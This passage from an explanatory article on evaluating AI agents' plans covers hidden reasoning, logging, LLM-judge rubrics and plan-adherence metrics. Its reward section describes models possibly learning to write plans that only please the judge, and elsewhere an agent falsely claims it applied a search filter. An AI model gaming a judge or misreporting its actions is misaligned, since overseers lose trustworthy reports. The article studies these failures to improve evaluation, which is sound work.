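No format was best for every model. Working alone, GPT-4.1 mini solved eight tasks with lists and eight with narratives. It succeeded in about 17 of the 40 runs on those tasks with lists and about 30 of 40 with narratives, so the gain came entirely from more consistent success. When Qwen was the executor, checklists had the highest achievement rate of the four formats, whichever model wrote them. The highest achievement rate overall was 10.7%, when Gemini followed GPT-4.1 mini's lists, but Gemini had the highest success rate (5.6%) when it followed its own narratives.

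These differences are small. The two leading success rates, 5.6% and 5.1%, each have a standard error of about 0.8 points. That is probably too low, because it matches what 790 independent runs would give, and five runs of the same task aren't independent. The models also date from the first half of 2025, so the pattern may differ or disappear in newer ones.

The evidence that planning itself helped is weaker than it looks. Agents using one kind of plan or another solved 45 of the 158 hard tasks at least once, and the researchers credit planning with every success because the earlier agents had failed all 25 times. But they never ran those earlier agents again on the hard tasks. The planning agents had at least 180 attempts at each task across all combinations and formats. If an agent has a 1% chance of solving a task, there is a 78% chance that it fails 25 times in a row and an 84% chance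 that it succeeds at least once in 180 attempts. The list of hard tasks was still shrinking when the researchers stopped adding runs. Fresh runs without plans would have shown how many of the 45 tasks needed only more attempts.

Plans made almost no difference on the 14 easy tasks. The main exception was Qwen, which solved only 12 of them with its own narratives. The researchers found that executors sometimes failed because an overly detailed plan led them to search for exact words or sections. Asking an agent for a plan can therefore make it worse at something it already does well.

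### Reasoning that providers hide

Most current models reason in text before they reply, sometimes at length. An agent repairing the calendar program might work out all four steps in that reasoning and then open the first file. An outside evaluator who can't read the reasoning would see no stated plan. An agent that isn't asked for a plan may therefore still have one, and asking may only move the plan to where the evaluator can read it.

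As of late 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI returns the full reasoning of its leading models. With Fable 5.2, developers get an encrypted copy that they can send back to the model but not read. They can also request a summary written by a different model. Anthropic warns that the model may refuse if a developer asks it to reveal its internal reasoning in an ordinary reply. OpenAI hides the reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra but reports how many tokens (pieces of text) it used. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide to the earlier GPT-5.5, developers get summaries only on request, and some organizations may have to verify their identity first.

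Google's practice is similar, at least up to the Gemini 3 series; its guide, *Gemini thinking*, doesn't cover Gemini 4. According to the guide, every reasoning step comes with an encrypted signature, and developers can turn on a summary. The summary may be empty, for example when the request was simple.

Summaries are useful for finding problems but risky to score. If a summary of the calendar repair doesn't mention the reproduction test, an evaluator can't tell whether the agent left it out of its plan or the summarizing model dropped it. It is safer to score only the plans in the agent's messages and tool calls. Hosted models are then scored on the same evidence as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and whose reasoning is often readable. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, for instance, explains how to pass on the full reasoning of its open-weight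 models.

Providers also limit the experiments that outsiders can run. Developers can't turn reasoning off in Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, nor in Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Google Cloud's *Thinking*, so they can't check what these models would do without a hidden plan. Editing an agent's history has also become harder. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a policy under which Fable 5.2 returns an error if a developer changes the messages, tools or system prompt that came before a piece of reasoning. The developer can drop the reasoning instead, but the model then continues without it. Either way, an evaluator couldn't repeat what Mehta and Datta did with Llama, which was to cut a plan out of the history and leave everything else unchanged.

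Anthropic introduced the rule to make it harder to train other models on Claude's reasoning without permission, a practice called distillation. Only the account that produced Fable 5.2's reasoning, or one linked to it, can reuse that reasoning. As a side effect, a second team that continues a shared run to check a published result will do so without the original reasoning.

### What to log

Mehta and Datta tested what happens when a harness shortens the history to save space. Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history and in 22.0% with only the system prompt and the four latest messages. Also keeping the plan didn't help (20.7%). The results for individual tasks had been lost, so they couldn't calculate confidence intervals for any of these figures.

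An evaluator should keep the following for every run:

- **Plan text.** Save each plan word for word, with the time, the step number and the request that prompted it. A plan that appears after the work is done is a report.
- **Revisions.** Save every version separately. If the agent overwrites its to-do list, the final copy may match its actions perfectly because the agent changed the list to fit them.
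- **Actions.** Include failed, repeated and rejected actions, with their exact inputs.
- **Tool results.** Save what the agent actually received. If the harness cut a long error message short, the agent may have missed the line that should have changed its plan.
- **Context shortening.** Record when the harness removed or summarized earlier messages and what was left. An agent that drops a step may no longer have had the plan in front of it.
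- **Seeds and settings.** Seeds are the numbers that start a program's random choices. Oota and colleagues used three (7, 13 and 42) and reported how much the results varied. Record the model version, effort level and order of any lists too. Fable 5.2 rejects custom settings for the randomness of its output, so repeated runs are the main way to measure its variation.
- **Reasoning status.** Note whether the provider returned full reasoning, a summary or nothing, and how many tokens the reasoning used. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users found that one type of summary came back empty on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Without a token count, an evaluator could mistake that fault for a model that hadn't reasoned at all.

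## Scoring the plan an agent states

Few tasks have formal rules that a program could check a plan against, so evaluators have people or LLM judges score the written plan from each run, using a rubric that describes what each score means.

### Extracting the plan and hiding the rest

The evaluator first takes the earliest plan from the log. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, the judge looks for a section labeled as a plan, then for planning notes or a to-do list. If it finds none of these, it must report that there is no plan and may not reconstruct one from the agent's actions. The evaluator should record such a run as missing a plan rather than score it 0, because zeros would make the average mix how often the agent plans with how well it plans.

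The judge should see the information the agent had when it wrote the plan: the request, the tools and their descriptions, and anything it had already looked at. Everything later should stay hidden, including the agent's actions, error messages and final result.

Hiding the outcome matters because a judge who knows how a run ended can easily find reasons for it in the plan. Suppose the agent plans to look for the 29 February crash in the date-reading code, where the bug report points, but the fault is in the code that draws the calendar page. The plan was reasonable when the agent wrote it, but a judge who has seen the repair fail may mark it down. A lucky success can also raise the score of a poor plan. The scores would then correlate with success even if planning had no effect on it, so researchers could not use them to test whether good plans lead to good results.

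Agent GPA, the method this paper introduced, gives the judge the whole trajectory and relies on an instruction to keep the outcome from affecting the score. The prompt says that mentioning any part of the execution is "an immediate failure of your task". Deleting the later steps is safer. An evaluator who already has scores from full trajectories can rescore a sample with those steps removed. If plans from failed runs gain points and plans from successful runs lose them, the outcome was affecting the original scores.

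Revised plans need a later cutoff so the judge can see what prompted the revision. Agent GPA's judge checks whether the agent had a good reason to replan and whether the new plan deals with the problem. In one example from the judge's prompt, the updated plan was identical to the one that had just failed. The judge gives a single score for the original plan and all its revisions, but separate scores would be more useful, since an agent may plan well at the start and recover badly.

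### A worked example

Agent GPA scores plans from 0 to 3. A plan gets 3 if it breaks the request into clear, necessary steps that the available tools can carry out. It gets 0 if it doesn't address the request or couldn't achieve it. Scores 1 and 2 share one description, roughly a workable plan with minor problems. To separate them, an evaluator could give 2 to a plan that would probably work as written and 1 to a plan that would probably need a major change.

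Suppose the agent can search, read and edit files and run commands. It has read the report of the calendar crash but hasn't opened any code. It writes:

1. Search for the code that handles dates.
2. Change the leap-year check so that it accepts 29 February.
3. Write a test that requests 29 February, and run it.
4. Run the program's existing tests.

This plan deserves a 2. It addresses the crash, the agent has the tools for every step, and the last step would catch damage to other parts of the program. However, in step 2 the agent assumes the leap-year check is at fault before reading it. The new test also comes only after the edit, so if it passes, the agent can't tell whether the edit fixed the crash or the test never reproduced it.

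The plan would earn a 3 if it said to write and run the test before editing anything, then find and correct the line that makes it fail. Without steps 3 and 4, the plan would get a 1, because the agent would have no way to discover that its guess was wrong. A plan that depended entirely on a debugging tool the agent doesn't have would get a 0. These scores don't depend on whether the agent goes on to fix the bug.

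### Agent GPA's separate judges

Jia and colleagues published Agent GPA (goal, plan, action) in October 2025. Seven of the eight authors list Snowflake, the data company that builds the tool, as their affiliation, and one of the three test sets came from Snowflake's data agent. The results therefore need independent confirmation.

The method uses a separate judge for each kind of fault. One checks whether the agent met the user's goal, and another scores the quality of the plan. The others cover the choice of tools, adherence to the plan, the details of each tool call, logical consistency and efficiency. Oota and colleagues have since adopted the plan-quality measure, alongside task success, for their own agents.

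The main test used 117 trajectories from a web research agent, in which experts had already marked the errors. Jia and colleagues developed their prompts on about half of them and tested the judges on the other 59, which contained 281 errors. Six judges, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, together caught 95% of the errors, while a single general judge caught about 55%. Part of that difference comes from having six chances to notice each error. The catch rate also doesn't count false alarms.

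The plan-quality judge was one of the weaker ones:

| Statistic | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human scores | 0.672 | How closely the judge's scores rise and fall with a person's (1 is perfect, 0 is no linear relationship) |
| Precision | 0.370 | The share of the judge's flags that were correct |
| Recall | 0.714 | The share of real plan errors that the judge caught |
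| Rerun agreement | 0.628, later 0.814 | How well the judge agrees with itself when it scores the same trajectory again |

A correlation of 0.672 is moderately good, but correlation ignores constant errors. A judge that always gave one point too many would still correlate perfectly with people. The judge did come within one point of the human score in 96.6% of trajectories, but one point is a large difference on a four-point scale.

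Precision and recall are based on only 14 plan errors. The published figures imply that the judge caught 10 of them and raised 17 false alarms. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 45% to 88%. The judge's accuracy was 92.5%, lower than the 95% it would have scored by never flagging anything, since 267 of the 281 errors had nothing to do with plan quality.

The 17 false alarms were apparently real errors that the human annotators had assigned to other judges, because the published accuracy matches a tally of only the 281 errors that the experts marked. If so, the judge was confusing bad plans with bad execution, which is a natural mistake for a judge that is given both. Jia and colleagues suggest that the true precision is higher because the judges also found genuine errors that the experts had missed, but that probably doesn't explain these false alarms.

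The figure for rerun agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

A value of 1 means that the reruns always agreed, and 0 means that they agreed no more than expected by chance. Over five runs, the plan-quality judge had the lowest agreement of the six, at 0.628. Jia and colleagues then used a program that repeatedly rewrote the prompt and favored versions whose scores varied least. The new prompts had more detailed criteria, and agreement rose to 0.814. But the program rewarded only consistency, and a rubric that gave 3 to every plan with more than five steps would be almost perfectly consistent yet nearly worthless. Evaluators should therefore compare a rewritten prompt with human scores again before they use it.

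### Scoring plans that nobody carries out

The outcome can't leak into the score if there is no outcome. In the Agent Planning Benchmark, which Sun and colleagues released in June 2026, models write plans but nobody runs them. Its 4,209 cases cover 22 domains, from software to travel, and fall into five settings:

| Setting | Cases | The model's task |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 1,109 | Write a complete plan, with every tool call, before seeing any results |
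| Step by step | 900 | Read the first part of a run and predict the next one to three actions |
| Extra tools | 1,500 | Plan despite two to ten irrelevant tools that look useful |
| Broken tool | 300 | Continue after a tool fails, with a substitute available |
| Impossible task | 400 | Recognize that the task can't be done and refuse |

In the first three settings, the judge (Gemini 3 Pro) gives each plan a pass or fail and a grade from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. It also flags six types of error:

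- misunderstanding the goal
- stopping early or leaving out part of the task
- breaking a constraint
- faulty logic, such as a missing prerequisite
- misusing a tool
- inventing tools or facts

A plan passes only if it has no errors. The calendar plan that earned 2 out of 3 would probably fail here for faulty logic, with a grade of perhaps 0.6. The grade can differ greatly from the pass rate because it distinguishes plans that nearly pass from very poor ones. GPT-4o passed only 19.5% of the whole-plan cases, but its average grade was 0.62.

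Sun and colleagues tested 12 models. Newer models have since replaced most of them. All 12 did better step by step than on whole plans, and the gap was much wider for weak models. GPT-5 passed 77.4% of the step-by-step cases and 74.5% of the whole-plan cases, while GPT-4o passed 57.6% and 19.5%. The two settings contain different cases, but a gap also appeared when the researchers compared them on the same 300 underlying tasks. A model that can choose a sensible next action may therefore be unable to plan the whole task in advance.

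Irrelevant tools also reduced pass rates more for whole plans than for step-by-step planning. They lowered GPT-5's pass rate from 77.3% to 55.4% on whole plans and from 85.3% to 78.7% step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72% of tasks made impossible by contradictory requirements but only 16% of those made impossible by a missing tool.

To check the judge, the researchers labeled 720 cases. The judge's verdicts matched their pass-or-fail labels in 92.2% of cases when it was given a correct solution, and in 80.8% when it wasn't. Evaluators who score plans for new tasks often have no model solution, so the lower figure is a better guide for them. There was little sign that having a solution biased the judge against plans that took another route. Its verdicts matched people's on 92.6% of 54 plans that were correct but different from the solution.

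However, the judge was somewhat lenient. It passed more plans than the researchers did for 10 of the 12 models, by up to 8.3 percentage points, so small differences between models on this benchmark may not be real. It overrated its own model's plans by 3.3 points, which is only two of about 60 plans. It overrated several other models' plans by more, which is mild evidence against favoritism.

### Checking judges against people

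*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested its judges on plans that models had revised several times. The benchmark has 307 household tasks with hidden constraints. A model might have to open a tight jar in a home with no butter knife, for a user who doesn't want to hold the jar under a running tap. Whenever a plan breaks a constraint, a simulated user points this out and the model tries again. The final plan counts as correct if it breaks no constraints and three LLM judges give it an average of at least 4 out of 5 on each of four qualities: feasible tools, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. GPT-5 did best, with 67.75% correct.

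One of GPT-5's failures shows why effectiveness needs its own score. The task was to fix a table lamp with damaged wiring. In the final eight-step plan, the user unplugs the lamp, ties a bag over the plug, writes a warning on the bag and stores everything in a box. The steps are specific, safe and in a sensible order, but they leave the lamp broken, so the judges gave the plan 1.33 for effectiveness.

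For a broader check, eight PhD-level annotators reviewed 240 runs using the judges' rubric. They scored the four qualities above and four others, including the order and concreteness of the steps. On six of the eight qualities, the human score exactly matched the judges' average in at least 60% of runs. The match rate was below 60% for physical plausibility and effectiveness, which matter most for whether a plan would work.

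More than 80% of all the scores were within one point of each other, but the pass mark is 4, so a one-point difference can turn a pass into a fail. Only one person reviewed each run, so the study can't show how often two people would have disagreed. Plausibility and effectiveness may be hard to judge, for people as well as models. The three judges agreed closely with one another, but they may make the same mistakes.

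### Counting what plans mention

A much simpler method is to count how many plans mention a particular thing. Ekne (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents*, had four models play 32 games of Risk, a board game of conquest. To win, a player had to control 65% of the territories. The models wrote a plan before each turn, and Ekne analyzed 946 saved turns to see how often the plans explicitly mentioned the final objective:

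| Model | Plans that mention the final objective |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.4% |

Longer plans have room to mention more, but Gemini still stood out after Ekne adjusted for length. It also mentioned the objective more often as it came closer to winning, from 39.8% of plans when it held fewer than 10 territories to all of them when it held 20 or more.

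A count like this is easy to make, and fixed rules give the same answer every time. The difference between Gemini and the others is so large that it almost certainly reflects a real difference in how they write plans. It's much weaker evidence about how well they keep the goal in mind, because all four models were instructed to win, and a model can follow its instructions without repeating them. Claude might plan to finish conquering South America because that would bring it closer to 65%, and the count would not include that plan. A plan could also open with the 65% target and then propose a pointless attack.

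Gemini won 20 of the 32 games, but its focus on the objective may not be the reason. When Ekne had the same cheaper model carry out every player's plans, Gemini's plans won 8 of 32 games and Claude's won 10.

Anyone who uses text coding should choose the words or phrases to count before looking at the results, then read a sample of plans with and without them to see how often the count is wrong. The method is also easy to game, because adding one stock sentence with a counted phrase to every plan would raise the rate to 100%.

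### Finding a judge's blind spots

LLM judges can be harder to game, but they have their own biases. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) cites earlier findings that judges tend to favor longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers from related models. When comparing agent trajectories, a judge may also prefer the run that reads more smoothly, even if the agent called a tool that doesn't exist or gave a real tool the wrong input. Lù and colleagues' judge similarly accepted an agent's false claim that it had applied a search filter.

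KC exposes these errors without human labels. A program damages a good answer in a known way, and the judge chooses between the two versions. The original is better by construction, so choosing the damaged version is a mistake. The judge sees each pair in both orders, which reveals any preference for a position.

For agent trajectories, KC defines nine types of damage. Five affect a tool call by changing an input, removing a required one, adding a meaningless one, swapping in the wrong tool or inserting a call to an invented tool. Three others remove a step, alter what a tool returned or cut the run off halfway. The last adds redundant steps, which makes the worse version longer, so a judge that prefers it is probably rewarding length.

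KC reports results only for ordinary text, not for trajectories. They come from one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, with ten original answers in each of four languages. In English, the judge chose the better answer 81.5% of the time, but it gave the same verdict when the two answers were swapped for only 63% of pairs. It preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 English trials (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi trials (25%). The samples are too small, and the judge too weak, to show how a leading model would do.

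They do show why evaluators should report each bias separately. KC combines them into one reliability score:

R = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × order consistency) × (1 − 0.8 × |position bias|) × (1 − 0.7 × max(0, 2v − 1)).

Here v is the share of padding trials in which the judge chose the padded answer. The last factor stays at 1 until v passes 0.5, so a judge can choose the padded answer almost half the time without lowering its score. As a result, the judge scored slightly higher in Hindi (0.714) than in English (0.700), although it chose the padded answer more than three times as often in Hindi.

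The same approach works for stated plans scored on a 0 to 3 rubric. An evaluator could take a good version of the calendar plan and delete the test, replace the search tool with an invented one, or move the edit before the search. Each change should lower the score. If the invented tool doesn't lower it, the judge isn't checking the tool list. Repeating the same steps in different words or rewriting them in more polished prose shouldn't raise the score.

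Someone has to confirm that each change makes the plan worse, because swapping two unrelated chores does no harm and deleting a redundant step improves the plan. Passing these tests is only a minimum standard, since real plans often have subtler flaws than a missing step.

### When the score becomes a reward

The flaws a judge misses matter more if developers use its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. This training makes a model more likely to produce whatever scores well, so the model may learn to plan better, but it may also learn to write plans that only look good to the judge.

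Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used such a reward in *PilotRL* to train models with seven or eight billion parameters. The models first learned to follow plans from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, and then to write their own. In the second stage, DeepSeek-V3 rated each plan from 1 to 5 for correctness, ease of execution and standard format. The reward combined these ratings with a score for output format and a score for completing the task. If the three parts count equally, raising a plan's ratings from 3 to 5 would earn about as much as turning a failed run into a success with some wasted steps.

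The design partly protects against empty plans, because completing the task always counts toward the reward and the final stage of training drops the plan ratings. However, DeepSeek-V3 also decided whether the agent had completed the task, and it simulated the environment during training. A plan that merely sounded convincing to DeepSeek-V3 might therefore get a high rating, favorable responses from the simulated environment and a lenient judgment of whether the task was completed.

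The trained Llama 3.1 8B model averaged 70.4 on six benchmarks, compared with 63.3 after ordinary reinforcement learning without plans. But DeepSeek-V3 also judged these results, so the scores can't show how much of the gain came from better planning rather than from appealing to the judge.

Sun and colleagues' experiments offer some indirect evidence, although they involved no training. They asked models to review and revise their own whole plans, either with or without a list of the six types of error that the judge looks for. Qwen3-VL-235B's pass rate rose from 29.3% to 58.0% with the list, but only to 35.3% without it. The list may have helped the model notice real faults, such as a missing part of the task, but some of the gain may come from the model tailoring its plans to the judge's criteria.

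In another experiment, Gemini 3 Pro criticized plans before the models revised them, and both versions were scored the same way. On τ²-bench, a benchmark for conversational agents, the pass rate of GPT-4o's plans rose from 35.0% to 65.5%. When GPT-4o carried out the plans, its average task reward rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. A large gain in plan score can evidently come with only a small gain in results, though the two scales aren't directly comparable. Neither experiment shows a model learning to deceive a judge.

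A more direct test would score a model's plans before and after training, using the judge that supplied the reward, a judge from another developer, and human raters. If only the training judge's scores rise, the model has probably learned what that judge scores highly. Evaluators should also repeat the damage tests on the trained model's plans, which may expose weaknesses in the scoring that the original plans did not. The simplest precaution is to reserve at least one planning measure for evaluation only.

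## Measuring whether the actions follow the plan

An agent can write an excellent plan and then ignore it, so plan adherence needs its own score. Plan adherence is the extent to which the agent's actions carry out the steps of its plan. To measure it, an evaluator compares the plan with the trajectory and decides which differences matter.

### Matching by position

The strictest method compares the first action with the first step of the plan, the second with the second, and so on. Suppose the plan is a, b, c, d and the agent does x, a, b, c, d. The extra action puts every step one position late, so nothing matches and the agent scores 0 out of 4, even though it did every step in order.

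Under position matching, one extra action near the start can sharply lower the score, and agents often take extra actions. In an ALFWorld run that Oota and colleagues reproduce, the agent planned to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent found the mug on the second countertop it tried, so it took one more action than planned, but it otherwise followed the plan. Position matching would give this run 1 out of 6.

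Comparing a run with a reference solution can cause a similar problem. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* warns that checking a run against an expected sequence of tool calls or steps, as Google's Vertex AI and LangChain's AgentEvals do, often penalizes valid runs that take another route. Matching actions to steps by position makes sense only when any extra action is an error, as it might be in a fixed procedure for shutting down a machine.

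### Scoring phases

Liu and colleagues get around the problem by sorting actions into phases. Their program labels each action of a coding agent as navigation, reproduction, patch, validation or something outside the plan, such as running tests that the repository already contained. It then calculates three scores:

PPC = planned phases that occur / all planned phases

POC = longest increasing subsequence of first occurrences / all planned phases

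PPF = all planned phases / (all planned phases + kinds of unplanned phase that occur)

PPC (plan phase compliance) measures coverage, POC (plan order compliance) measures order, and PPF (plan phase fidelity) measures the absence of unplanned phases. Overall plan compliance is their geometric mean:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3).

POC is based on the largest set of planned phases that first occur in the plan's order, each at a later step than the one before. It equals the number of phases in that set divided by the total number of planned phases.

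In the run mentioned earlier, SWE-agent tried to reproduce a bug before looking through the code. It worked on reproduction in steps 1 to 4, began navigation at step 5, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. In the plan's order (navigation, reproduction, patching, validation), the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. Removing the 5 leaves three increasing numbers, so POC is 3/4. The run contains all four planned phases and no others, so PPC and PPF are both 1, and PC is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91.

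In another run, the agent read code for three steps, patched it at the fourth and submitted the result. It covered two of the four phases, so PPC is 0.5. Those two were in the right order, but POC still divides by four, which makes it 0.5 as well. PPF is 1, so PC is 0.25^(1/3), or about 0.63.

The action sequence x, a, b, c, d scores much higher here than under position matching. If each letter is a phase and x is not in the plan, PPC and POC are both 1 and PPF is 4/5, which gives a PC of 0.93.

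PC can be misleading because mediocre runs can get high scores. An agent that did all four phases in a random order would average about 0.84. One that did them in reverse order would score 0.63, the same as the agent that skipped half the plan. Skipping a phase also lowers the score more than misplacing one, because it reduces both PPC and POC. Evaluators should therefore publish the three parts as well as the overall score.

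The formulas also ignore repetition. An agent can open one irrelevant file, write a test, edit, validate and then make no progress for 200 steps without lowering its score, as long as it adds no new kind of phase. Liu and colleagues found only a very weak correlation between PC and the size of a run or the number of loops in it. Devstral-small, the most compliant of the four models they tested, had by far the longest and most repetitive runs.

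### How closely coding agents followed a standard plan

A study by Liu and colleagues, first released in April 2026, covers 21,120 SWE-agent trajectories from four models under eight plan settings: the standard four-phase plan, no plan, and six variations that remove, add, reorder or repeat phases. The main experiments used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

Since everything depends on the phase labels, the researchers checked 320 actions and found a kappa of 0.99. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

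κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The scale is read like Krippendorff's alpha, so 0.99 is almost perfect agreement. Such high agreement is plausible here because it is usually obvious whether a command edits a file or runs a test.

The published averages are separate for bugs the agent fixed and bugs it didn't. Combining them in proportion gives these results for the standard plan:

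| Model | Coverage (PPC) | Order (POC) | No unplanned phases (PPF) | Overall (PC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Devstral-small nearly always went through the four phases in order. The other models often skipped the reproduction test, and the two DeepSeek models often tried to reproduce the bug before they had read the code. Liu and colleagues suspect that habits from training compete with the plan, and that the plan loses influence as the prompt fills up with files and error messages.

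The PPF column shows that the measure penalizes unplanned work even when it is useful. Devstral-small's score of 0.80 is what an agent would get if it added one unplanned phase to every run (4/5). Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini both frequently ran the repository's existing tests, which the plan doesn't mention but Liu and colleagues consider good practice. This habit also accounts for most of the gap between GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3. Without the penalty for unplanned phases, their overall scores would have been almost equal, at roughly 0.82 and 0.83.

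Average compliance seems fairly stable. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and kept only the bugs that a model either always fixed or never fixed, which left 287 to 401 of the 500, depending on the model. Compliance on these bugs was nearly the same as on the full set.

Plan compliance was lower on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, by 13% on average across the models and plan settings. On Pro, the agents spent most of their effort repeatedly reading and patching, and often never reached validation. This comparison used only 31 tasks, chosen because at least one of the models could solve them with the standard plan. The Pro tasks are harder and less likely to have appeared in training. The agents may therefore follow plans less well when the work is difficult, or familiarity with the Verified tasks may have helped them comply there.

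### Checking individual steps

Phases work well when every task has the same plan, but they are less useful for stated plans, which differ from task to task and often name particular objects. An agent that planned to clean a mug but cleaned a plate has done the right kind of action but hasn't followed its plan.

A September 2026 study by Oota and colleagues checks the steps themselves. Their agent first chooses one of four planning modes. In predefined mode, it writes the whole plan in advance and doesn't change it. In sequential mode, it takes one step at a time and updates the rest. In hierarchical mode, it splits the task into subgoals, and in search mode, it produces several candidate plans to try. An ordinary agent loop then works on the task with the plan in its prompt, but the agent isn't forced to follow the plan.

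A program then checks whether the run kept the structure of the plan. It removes any text that doesn't describe an action, then tries to match each remaining step to an action with the same intent and target. Each benchmark has its own matching rules. A run passes only if every step that can be checked has a match and the matches come in the declared order. Extra actions in between are allowed, so the run with the mug should pass.

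The program doesn't check whether an action worked. An agent that tried to open a locked drawer would get credit for the step "open the drawer", and only a separate check would show that the attempt had failed.

The researchers tested three models from 2026 on ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified and two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena). This table gives the percentage of runs that kept the declared structure, overall and by the number of steps in the plan. Each figure is an average over three seeds where available.

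| Benchmark | Model | Overall | Under 4 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 21.5 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.6 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
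| | Gemma-4-26B | 28.2 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.9 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 24.7 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 61.4 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 32.5 |

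The paper's summary gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, but Gemma kept the structure in only 12.1% of its SWE-bench runs. Some cells contain few runs. For instance, the 53.3% for DeepSeek's shortest ALFWorld plans has a standard deviation of 37.7 points across seeds.

Longer plans did worse, partly because a run must match every step and each extra step is another chance to fail. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step in turn, whatever the plan's length, would keep the structure of 51% of three-step plans, 33% of five-step plans, 21% of seven-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans. DeepSeek's results on Mind2Web are fairly close to this pattern, so they don't show that the agent became less likely to carry out each step as its plans grew. Gemma's fall on ALFWorld, from 91.7% to 4.8%, is much too steep to fit a constant chance per step, but the tasks with longer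 plans may have been harder.

To compute a partial score, the evaluator finds the largest number of planned steps that the agent took in order and divides it by the length of the plan. An agent that does nine steps out of ten then scores 0.9 instead of failing. If the plan is a, b, c, d, the sequence x, a, b, c, d scores 4 out of 4 because the extra step doesn't lower the score.

Comparing agents by their overall adherence rates can also be misleading when their plans differ in length. An agent that plans only to "fix the bug" can hardly fail to follow its plan, while one that lists twelve precise steps could deviate at any of them. On WebArena, Gemma's overall rate was 19 points higher than Qwen's, but its plans were also shorter, averaging 5.6 steps compared with 6.7. Gemma's rate was higher at every plan length, so length did not explain the whole difference. Evaluators should compare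 agents at each plan length before ranking them, and should report plan quality alongside adherence so that agents don't get credit for vague plans.

The same caution applies to comparing planning modes. On ALFWorld, the three models kept the structure of 30.5–49.4% of their sequential plans but only 0.8–11.4% of their hierarchical ones, which were about twice as long. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek kept its sequential plans more often than its predefined ones (56.6% against 29.0%), although the two kinds were similar in length. On SWE-bench, the order was reversed (23.0% against 29.6%). Search plans had rates close to zero, but they list alternatives. An agent that finds a tomato in the fridge has no reason to carry out its other plan to look on the countertop. Oota and colleagues therefore warn against comparing search directly with the other modes.

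### Skipped steps and unfinished plans

An agent may fail to complete a plan because it ran out of time. Oota and colleagues show how large this effect can be in a second set of runs, where a separate program for each mode gives the agent its steps in the declared order. These runs show how much of each plan the agent could finish within the limit of 24 environment steps. They don't measure how well an agent would follow a plan on its own, because the programs keep the plan's structure by design.

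On ALFWorld, the models completed 79–85% of the steps in their hierarchical plans and finished the whole plan in 30–41% of tasks. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans averaged nearly 14 steps, and it completed only about 16% of them. It may have been working through the plan until the program stopped it, so a score that treated every missing step as a departure from the plan could greatly overstate how much it departed.

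The evaluator should record where each run ended and why. A missing step counts as skipped if the agent went on to a later step or declared the task finished. If the run hit its limit first, the evaluator should mark the remaining steps as not reached and leave them out of the adherence score. The number of unreached steps is still worth reporting, since a plan that would take three times the limit is a poor plan.

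### Why people disagree about adherence

To test their program, Oota and colleagues asked two people to judge whether each of 100 ALFWorld runs had kept the declared structure. The program's agreement with each person was low (kappa of 0.31 and 0.34), and so was the two people's agreement with each other (kappa of 0.35). They gave the same answer for 71 runs, but would have matched on about 55 by chance.

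Oota and colleagues point out that the program agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This is some evidence against a systematic fault in the program, but it doesn't make the scores reliable. If two people who read the same runs disagree about 29 of them, the percentages in the table are rough at best, and differences of a few points between models may be noise. The check also covered only ALFWorld, and the other benchmarks have their own matching rules.

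One published run suggests why it is hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. The agent planned to find a pillow and put it on the sofa, then do the same with a second pillow. It picked up the first pillow and immediately reached for the second, apparently without success. It then put the first on the sofa, went back for the second and put that on the sofa as well. A reader could say that the agent kept to the plan because it delivered the pillows one after the other, or that it broke the order by reaching for the second before it had put down the first.

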